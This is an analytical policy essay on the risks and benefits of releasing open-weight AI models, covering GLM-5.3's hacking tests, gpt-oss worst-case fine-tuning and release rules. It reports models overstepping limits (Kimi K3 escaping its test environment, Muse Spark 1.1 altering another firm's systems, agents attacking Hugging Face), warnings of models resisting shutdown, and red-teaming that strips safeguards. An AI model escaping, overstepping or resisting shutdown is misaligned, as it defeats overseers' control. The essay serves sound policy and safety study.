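A staged release lets a company gather information a little at a time. In the worked example, waiting six months loses 10 in benefits if the model is safe, while waiting two weeks loses only about 0.8. Suppose the company gives outside testers those two weeks and never publishes a model they find dangerous. Finding a dangerous model prevents a loss of 150, minus the benefits the model would have brought. The two-week delay roughly breaks even if testers find 6 per cent of the dangerous models, whereas a six-month delay requires them to find 71 per cent. The company can then add another stage whenever it expects to learn enough to justify the further delay.

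Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 resembled this. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's security controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). According to the model card, the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. A developer surprised by its own model has a lot to learn, so some delay was clearly sensible. But a stage has option value only if a bad result can stop the next stage. Because Z.AI announced the length of the delay in advance, outsiders could not know which results would have made it withhold the weights.

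A developer can also release weights in stages, starting with the smallest model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. This is the closest equivalent to drilling a test well, because outsiders can retrain a small model and reveal uses that the developer didn't foresee. Their findings may not apply to a larger model, which can have abilities that the smaller one lacks entirely. This limitation matters most for the abilities people worry about, such as guiding an amateur through difficult laboratory work.

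However many stages a release has, the last one makes the full weights available, and some information comes only after that. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is widely used, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making technologies flexible and introducing them gradually, so that people could discover mistakes while they were still easy to correct.

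Closed models fit his advice quite well, because a company can still change them after customers have come to depend on them. With open weights, the developer's control ends before most users have tried the model. In late October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Epoch AI reported that the model could exploit the delay between Firefox's developers publishing the code for a repair and users getting the update. GLM-5.3 could work backwards from the code to the flaw and build a working attack for roughly $1,000 each time. Browser makers can respond by delivering repairs faster, but Z.AI can apply the lesson only to its next model.

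## What the evidence shows about the dangers and benefits of open models

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that an open model can do real damage. But attackers might have found similar help elsewhere, so the attacks don't show how much danger Z.AI added by publishing the weights. This added danger is the marginal risk of the release, and many arguments about the evidence are about how to measure it.

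### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Kapoor and colleagues brought marginal risk to the centre of the debate in February 2024. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. In most cases, earlier studies had not clearly assessed what open models added to closed models or to older tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that an analyst should work through six steps:

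1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the imaginary case of Heron, the model broke into nine practice networks in a test, compared with six for the best existing open model. That test belongs to the fourth step. It does not show whether hospitals could repair their systems in time, which is the fifth step.

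In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited automated detection of software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, because people already had experience with similar tools. They added that the risk would change as models and defences changed.

The baseline also moves with every release. Suppose a regulator allows any model that breaks into at most three more practice networks than the best open model already available. Heron passes, and its release raises the baseline from six to nine. A rival that breaks into twelve then passes too, and two more releases bring the total to eighteen out of twenty. The regulator has therefore allowed, over four releases, an increase it would have blocked in a single release.

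GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.AI released it in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI then found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking, and by mid-September it considered GLM-5.3 the strongest open model at hacking. A developer comparing its own model with the best open model at hacking would have faced three different standards in about three months.

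A regulator could fix the baseline at the models available on a certain date, or set a ceiling that no open model may pass. But once a dangerous model is public, withholding an equivalent one protects nobody. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for a company deciding whether to release one model, while a government writing a rule for all models has to consider their total risk. Zhang adds that marginal-risk results can mislead when researchers use different baselines, because how dangerous a model looks depends on which models it is compared with.

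Under More's principle, anyone proposing a restriction has to say what it would prevent, which leads to the question of marginal risk. Someone who favours precaution will also want a ceiling on total risk. Supporters of the two approaches could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about the fourth release in the Heron series.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI considered both the total and the marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to make them as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

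They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one copy, with web access, on biology problems and another on hacking puzzles.

The biology copy improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model that it had rated below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. In four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528. The copy was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

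The copy retrained for hacking hardly improved on the original. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no abilities hidden by refusals for retraining to uncover, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but repeated failures on a live system would attract attention.

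OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why the company released the models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public.

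That second comparison has a weakness. The rivals were close mostly to the ordinary version of gpt-oss, while the retrained version was generally the best of the open models. OpenAI didn't retrain the rivals, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added, though nobody knows by how much. Even the ordinary gpt-oss clearly beat its open rivals on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures that experts had used but never published online.

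The tests may also have missed some of gpt-oss's own abilities. The training data were limited, the tools were simple, and most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. An attacker could also give the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

Weak precaution requires roughly what OpenAI did when it spent money on a serious search for danger before taking a step it couldn't reverse. A strong version would still forbid the release, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove safety. Max More would probably allow it, though he might object that OpenAI designed most of the tests and judged the results itself. Outsiders can now use the published weights to investigate how much more dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. How much doubt a developer may leave unresolved before publishing still depends on whether the default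 is to release or to withhold.

Both sides should be careful about applying this result to later models. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release was a large step. They also thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help people do laboratory work by hand, which written questions can't show. They assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without.

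These percentages correspond to about four people in the AI group and five in the other. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, so the trial can't show that AI makes novices less likely to succeed. More people succeeded at individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval around that estimate was wide.

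A modest gain on each task could greatly increase the chance of completing a whole sequence. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50 to 70 per cent, a 1.4-fold gain. The chance of completing all five rises from 3 per cent (0.5⁵) to 17 per cent (0.7⁵). The trial found no such increase. Perhaps the true gain on each task was smaller, or perhaps one very hard step stopped nearly everyone, with or without AI.

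The trial measured what AI adds for beginners. It did not measure what open weights add beyond closed models, and it provides little evidence about people with some training, who may benefit more from the same advice. The models tested were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026.

Still, given this result, anyone who inferred from high test scores that mid-2025 models would turn amateurs into capable biologists should now think that less likely. A supporter of precaution can accept this and insist on a new trial before a much stronger biology model is released. A supporter of More's principle would welcome the trial but object to withholding every new model while researchers recruit another 153 people. Both could agree that a trial could show whether newer models help amateurs more, but they disagree about whether the developer must wait for the results.

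### GLM-5.3 and hacking

The evidence on hacking is newer and more worrying. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported on the company's tests of the model. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to selected defenders. Kumari (2026) gives several of the scores in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and the security research firm Irregular ran separate tests.

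| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Build a complete attack on part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Take full control of a vulnerable program | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: none |
| Irregular | Carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test |

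The gap of six successes on the Chrome test could be due to chance. Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model, which found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two publicly known flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

Irregular's results put GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model that Irregular had tested, and it refused none of the offensive tasks. The article also cites a US government estimate that the model trailed leading American systems by around four months. GLM-5.3 may be nearly level with Mythos Preview at attacking a single program but weaker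 at keeping a long operation going, though the tests differ too much to be sure.

Irregular also found that, in one test of the model's ability to find flaws in public code, the model had reconstructed code from memory in about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* explains that this did not break the test's rules but left it unclear whether the model had discovered the flaws itself. If it was partly remembering them, it may do worse on a hospital's private software.

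Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that the company was considering going public at the time. The article also calls the weakness of the safeguards unsurprising, since modified open models are common, and says that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. These are good reasons to check Anthropic's conclusions, but the tests by Irregular and CAISI support the central claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking for an open model.

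Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's tests. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that when the company launched GLM-5.3, it defended its approach as a way to give smaller security teams and open-source developers advanced defensive tools, so that a few closed-model companies would not control those tools. Fasano and colleagues agree that the model can help defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

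Both sides can accept the scores and still disagree about whether attackers or defenders will get more out of the model, which no laboratory test has established. Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If software companies have repaired most of those flaws and their customers have installed the repairs, GLM-5.3 is less dangerous than its scores suggest.

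A precautionary regulator could have asked Z.AI to wait longer than two weeks without settling this. The model nearly matched a closed model whose developer thought it too dangerous for general use, which is credible evidence of serious harm. A proactionary regulator would have asked how many attacks the longer wait would prevent, and nobody could have given a figure. Under Thierer's stricter wording, only actual harm counts, so the test scores wouldn't have justified any delay.

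### How long built-in safeguards last

GLM-5.3 came with several safeguards, including training to refuse malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests. According to Tom's Hardware, the unaltered model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models.

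Some of the techniques in this comparison relied only on misleading the model, and Z.AI might have stopped them with better training. But no developer of an open model can prevent someone from altering a copy of the weights, whereas Anthropic's customers never get the weights.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most hope to make the retraining expensive and difficult, which could still stop an amateur even if it doesn't stop a state.

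Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, but the results are mixed. In some experiments, it greatly reduced what a model knew about biological dangers. One method needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several sets of biology data, but the model still did about as well on biology as a similar closed model trained without that halving.

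Casper and colleagues suggest that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic or trying to stop a general behavior such as toxic language. Removing a field might suit a model meant for legal or office work, which doesn't need virology, but it suits Heron badly because repairing a fault requires knowledge of how attacks exploit it.

Precautionary and proactionary developers have little reason to disagree about these facts. Neither can count refusals as lasting protection, so both should judge a model by what it can do after someone has removed its refusals. A precautionary developer would treat weak safeguards as a reason to withhold the weights. A proactionary developer who follows More would look for protection outside the model, such as faster software repairs, and would still ask the regulator to show that this protection isn't enough.

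### Harm that investigators have traced to open models

The clearest documented harm from open models is the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making it. This evidence meets even Thierer's demand for proof of actual harm, but it doesn't show that language models have caused comparable harm.

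For language models, the public evidence is thinner. Researchers have found versions retrained specifically for malicious tasks, which is stronger evidence of intent than of damage. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' fears that GLM-5.2 would make hacking cheaper, since it rivalled leading closed models and cost about half as much to run. Those fears were about possible attacks, not attacks already traced to the model.

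The small number of misuse cases traced to open models is weak evidence that these models are safe, because criminals who run a model privately leave no record with its developer. If criminals used open models in 20 serious attacks, and investigators had a 5 per cent chance of identifying the model in each, the chance that they would identify none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Companies with closed models monitor their users and publish reports of misuse, so a count of known incidents overstates the danger of closed models relative to open ones.

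The best-known AI intrusion of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, came from closed models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but it meant OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

Supporters of the two principles should be able to agree that the harm from abuse imagery justifies action, and More's own rules put proven threats first. They may still disagree about the remedy. A precautionary lawmaker might require developers to show that a new image model can't easily produce such material, while a proactionary one might prefer to prosecute offenders and the people who distribute models made to produce it. They also disagree about how much to infer from the small number of known hacking attacks after years of open models.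 Someone who favours release will count it as evidence that the risk is low, while someone who favours precaution will reply that nobody was in a position to see such attacks.

### What researchers and defenders gain

Kapoor and colleagues argue that many kinds of research on AI safety and security need access to a model's weights. Scientists also need to repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do if the experiments used a closed model that the company has since retired. Some projects need a model without filters. One used AI to simulate human behaviour, including the toxic messages people write to each other, which most closed models would have suppressed.

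Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek's open R1 model let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Open weights also let Anthropic alter GLM-5.3, a competing model from Z.AI, and measure the effect on its refusals. Z.AI can't do the same to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the public has to rely more heavily on what Anthropic chooses to report about that model.

Some research requires more than a model's weights. To find out whether a model learned a prejudice from its training data, for example, a researcher also needs the data, which most developers of open models keep private.

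The best evidence that open models help defenders is still Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion, in which it turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The investigators had to examine more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, and running the model on their own machines kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to "have a capable model you can run on your own infrastructure" ready before an attack.

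This is one incident, described by a company whose business is hosting open models. GLM-5.2 helped explain the attack but didn't prevent it. A closed-model company could also solve part of the problem by checking customers' identities and relaxing the safeguards for defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic already have programmes of this kind. But an organisation under attack may have no time to apply for access, and may be unwilling to send its passwords to anyone.

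Supporters of release can fairly say that the benefit at Hugging Face is proven, while much of the danger from GLM-5.2 is still hypothetical. More's priorities would then favour publication. The precautionary reply is that defenders already had GLM-5.2, so to justify publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI would need evidence that it lets defenders do things they couldn't do with GLM-5.2. Researchers could test this by giving both models to defenders in a simulated attack. Until they do, supporters of release lack a measurement of marginal benefit, just as opponents often lack one of marginal risk.

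### Prices and competition

Businesses mostly want open models because they are cheap. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the bank Revolut reports that its coding costs fell by 90 per cent after it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open ones. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open models over the following year.

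Revolut's figure is self-reported, and it doesn't show whether the engineers got as much done or how much the company would have saved with a cheaper closed model. CAISI, by contrast, found in 2025 that OpenAI's smaller closed model GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 tests. But as Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out, CAISI had compared a huge open model with a small closed one. The comparison also left out other open models. Both results are compatible with open models often being cheaper, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the average saving.

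Open models may also benefit customers of closed models by putting downward pressure on prices. In an open letter in July 2026, Microsoft, Mistral AI and other companies argued that this competition stops the gains from AI ending up in a few hands. Several signatories sell or build on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Open developers have disadvantages that limit the competition. Kapoor and colleagues note that these developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they lack information that closed companies use to improve theirs.

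Supporters of release can cite these savings against a general ban, but they are a weak argument against delaying a single model, because existing open models would keep competing.

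## How release rules in use assign the burden of proof

Governments and AI companies have had to choose defaults for releasing open weights without waiting for better evidence. Every rule has to specify what happens if nobody proves anything, who must show what, which findings trigger a restriction, and who decides.

Several current positions come from a public argument in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones. Dozens of technology companies then signed a letter against restricting such models, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and Anthropic replied with a statement. In August the technology-policy scholar MacCarthy (2026) objected in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government was exempting open models from its safety reviews.

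| Rule or proposal | Default | Who must show what | What triggers a restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government advice, July 2024 | Release | The government must show that open weights add a danger | Evidence of added danger | The government |
| US voluntary review, as of August 2026 | Release of open weights, apparently without review | Apparently nobody, if the weights are open | Nothing in the review itself | The developer |
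| EU AI Act | Release, with extra duties for the strongest models | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | A breach of these duties or a serious systemic risk | The developer first, then the European Commission |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Release for weaker models, restraint at the frontier | The company must document a margin of safety for its strongest models | No such margin | The company |
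| Industry letter, July 2026 | Release | In effect, those who want limits must justify them | No broad limits | The developer |
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2026 | Release for weaker models, testing first for stronger ones | Tests must show how dangerous the model is | Not specified | Not specified |
| MacCarthy's proposal, August 2026 | Review before release | The developer must reduce the risks to an acceptable level | A failed assessment | The government |

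Most release rules in use combine the two principles. Developers may publish weaker models fairly freely, as More would want, but someone has to produce evidence about the strongest models before or soon after their release. Even the strictest rules require proof of safety only for the strongest models. Brooks similarly proposes release as the default, with independent evaluations for frontier models. MIRI's demand for confidence that a release will cause no significant harm is one of the few that put the whole burden of proof on the developer.

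### The American exemption for open weights

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them. NTIA counted a danger as a reason to restrict weights only if it was greater than the danger from each of three sources: similar closed models, other technology such as search engines and small AI models, and weights that were already public.

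To block Heron, the imaginary model that finds faults in old software, an official would have had to show that criminals could do more harm by downloading it than by using a similar model through an API, and that neither a search engine nor an existing open model would help them as much. NTIA conceded that current evidence made such comparisons hard to assess for future models. When release is the default, that difficulty favours the developer. This is close to More's principle, although NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

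By August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary review programme for new models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers). MacCarthy agrees with the campaigners that a ban would have been a terrible idea, but thinks exempting open models from review goes too far. He calls the review of closed models voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention.

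If MacCarthy is right about the exemption, the government scrutinizes most closely the models whose developers can still withdraw them. A precautionary approach would do the opposite. A defender of the exemption could answer that the most disturbing incidents of 2026 involved closed models. MacCarthy accepts that but adds that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

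Meta planned to publish the weights of its next model, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, doing so would spare the model from review, even though Meta would lose the power to correct it. The previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, which was closed, altered another company's systems during a security test after an outside tester's mistake let it reach the internet. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it had opened that model to the public through an API.

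Some people defend the exemption by arguing that reviewing an open model is pointless, since users can remove the safeguards that the reviewers examined. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by distilling or retraining them. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can still cut off a customer it catches doing this. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards before they begin their review, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

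### European duties without a licence

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats all but the strongest open models leniently. Their developers can skip some of the documentation that closed developers must provide. If a model poses what the Act calls *systemic risk*, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its dangers, report serious incidents and keep it secure, whether or not the weights are public.

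EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so classifies it as posing systemic risk, once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut the classification but has to supply the arguments. This is a small reversal of the burden of proof, and it depends on a number that anyone can check. The number is a crude measure of danger, because a company could train a model with half that amount of computing, concentrate on hacking, and end up with something more dangerous than a much larger model without that focus. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, but it would first have to learn what the model can do.

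Under the Act, a developer notifies the Commission, carries out its own assessment and may then publish the model without the Commission's permission. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also commit to a written framework for managing systemic risks. If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

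That power works well for closed models, but the Commission can't recall private copies of open weights. Nearly all of the law's protection for open models therefore has to come from the assessment that developers carry out themselves before release. The threat of fines may make a developer more careful, but fines can't undo a release.

### Openness and control in China

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle in which leaders encourage companies to grow when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. Until recently, these controls hardly applied to open weights. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* explains that Chinese rules mainly covered public online services inside the country, while companies treated weights on international platforms as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals.

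According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6 per cent of them, about 31, came with published safety-test results. Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders could not tell.

In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities. These steps fit the second half of Carnegie's cycle, since Chinese companies now lead in open models. They also show that control does not require a ban, because a company can remove a dangerous ability and publish the rest.

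### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has gone further than most of its rivals, though it started from a low base. In December 2025 it published its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests in the documentation. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called skipping such tests extremely irresponsible, if the company had really done so. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

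DeepSeek rates each new model separately in each area. It ignores general rankings and compares the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, as 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) sets out what each level requires.

| Level | Ability in the area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
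| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Analyse how close the model comes to the company's red lines, apply strict safeguards, test it without guardrails, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show, in an internal record, that a margin of safety separates the remaining risk from the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

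Suppose DeepSeek had built Heron, which broke into nine practice networks, while the best open model broke into six and the best closed model broke into twelve. Heron would be at L2 for hacking. It might be at L1 for biology, because a model trained on software faults may know little about viruses. If Heron had broken into twelve networks, it would be at L3 for hacking, and DeepSeek could not publish it unless the analysis found a sufficient margin.

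A *margin of safety* means that the estimated danger must stay below the red line even after allowing for error. For example, the red line might be a model helping 30 per cent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. If the estimate for a new model is between 5 and 15 per cent, the model has a margin. If the estimate is between 10 and 40 per cent, it doesn't, even though the middle of that range is below the line. Better tests could narrow the range enough to allow the release. This rule differs from NTIA's approach in counting uncertainty against publication.

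At L3, DeepSeek has adopted a form of strong precaution, but the company has to prove only that the remaining risk is well below a chosen limit, not that nobody will ever misuse the model. The rule can therefore be satisfied, and it largely avoids Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids everything. It also doesn't forbid use through an API, because DeepSeek assesses that separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that approval for one channel doesn't carry over to the other, so a model could be available on DeepSeek's servers but never for download.

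If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can also pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability would often be best for users who want the model for something else.

The weakest part of the policy is that a model's level depends on what rivals have released. Heron would drop to L1 as soon as another company published a stronger open model, the same drift that affects any comparison of marginal risk. Closed launches can lower a model's level too. If a closed company launches a model that breaks into eighteen networks, a DeepSeek model that breaks into twelve falls from L3 to L2. DeepSeek then no longer needs to document a margin, even though criminals still have no open model as capable as its own and the closed launch has not made hospitals any safer.

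Two other parts of the policy may limit the damage. DeepSeek still compares L2 models with its red lines, which don't have to move when rivals improve. 程 adds that the company records each release's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one. A series of small steps like the one from six networks to eighteen should therefore show up in its records, though the committee would decide whether to stop the fourth release.

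The committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Most of the people who judge the evidence therefore work for a company that gains users by publishing models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether voluntary commitments like these will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interest. Actualno reports that the red lines depend mainly on expert judgement, and the record of the margin is internal. Outsiders who wanted to know why DeepSeek had published an L3 model would have to rely on the summary in its documentation.

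The tests themselves may be too easy to pass. According to 赵, DeepSeek runs its guardrail-free test with the protections of its online service switched off, so that the model is closer to what an outsider would download. An attacker would also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, as OpenAI's testers did with gpt-oss. If DeepSeek doesn't do the same, it will underestimate the danger of any model that still refuses during the test.

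DeepSeek has begun to allow outside assessment of its models. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the assessment on 25 November. But when DeepSeek announced its policy, it had not closed any model under it, so nobody yet knows how the committee will act when a popular model fails.

### Anthropic and the industry letter

The industry letter appeared three days before Anthropic's reply of 27 July. PPC Land counts 77 organisations among the signatories, while eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) mentions more than 50 companies. The signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged policymakers not to place broad limits on open weights. OpenAI signed later, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported shortly before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic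 shared a position against open-model advocates. The letter leaves room for narrow limits, so a company could sign it and still want tests for the strongest models.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for hacking risks, biological risks and alignment risks, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Weaker models would be exempt.

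Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about what to assume before anyone has run the tests. They argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas even Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, needed a long effort to protect people. He doesn't want lawmakers to assume his own view either, and would use tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger.

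Mandatory testing is neutral between the two principles only when the tests give clear answers. When the results are ambiguous, the decision still has to favor one principle, and Anthropic doesn't specify what happens to the model or who would judge the results. A government could require the test and let the developer publish unless the result was plainly bad, or it could require a clear pass. Both laws would make testing mandatory, but a supporter of More could accept the first and would oppose the second.

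### Who sets the threshold

A company's interests affect how high it wants the threshold for requiring evidence before release. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, shares Brooks's worry that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. Open developers gain from a high threshold, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

A fixed testing cost weighs much more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If a full set of tests costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of it on testing one model, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends 25 per cent. Exempting weaker models solves most of this problem, because few start-ups can train a model near the frontier. The exemption doesn't help a small company that has trained such a model, or one that has retrained somebody else's. Public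 funding for the tests would help both.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as where the threshold is set. Computing power is easy to verify, but it only loosely predicts danger, and it becomes a worse predictor as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Comparing a model with its rivals tracks the risk its release would add, but the standard shifts as rivals release new models. A red line based on what a model helps people do is closest to the harm, but it is also the hardest to measure and the easiest for an interested company to interpret in its own favour. A legislature could use computing power to decide which models need testing and a red line to decide which of those may be released. An independent body would have to set the red line, since neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic is a disinterested judge of its competitors.

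### What to do with inconclusive tests

The burden of proof matters more when tests are often inconclusive. Suppose 100 models exceed the threshold, and publishing 10 of them would do serious harm. The following results are invented, but their proportions are plausible.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 4 | 2 |
| Inconclusive | 5 | 38 |
| Clearly safe | 1 | 50 |

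If a regulator must prove danger, developers publish 94 models, 6 of them dangerous, and 2 safe models stay closed. If developers must prove safety using the same tests, they publish 51 models, 1 of them dangerous, and 40 safe models stay closed. Moving the burden to developers prevents 5 dangerous releases and 38 safe ones.

That exchange is worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous release is more than 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6 times the benefit of a safe one. The harm may well fall below that threshold for a model that makes fraud a little cheaper, but it would be far above it for a model that could help start a pandemic, compared with the benefit of publishing a typical model. The calculation therefore supports placing the burden of proof on developers for some dangers but not others. Rating each area separately, as DeepSeek does, makes this distinction possible.

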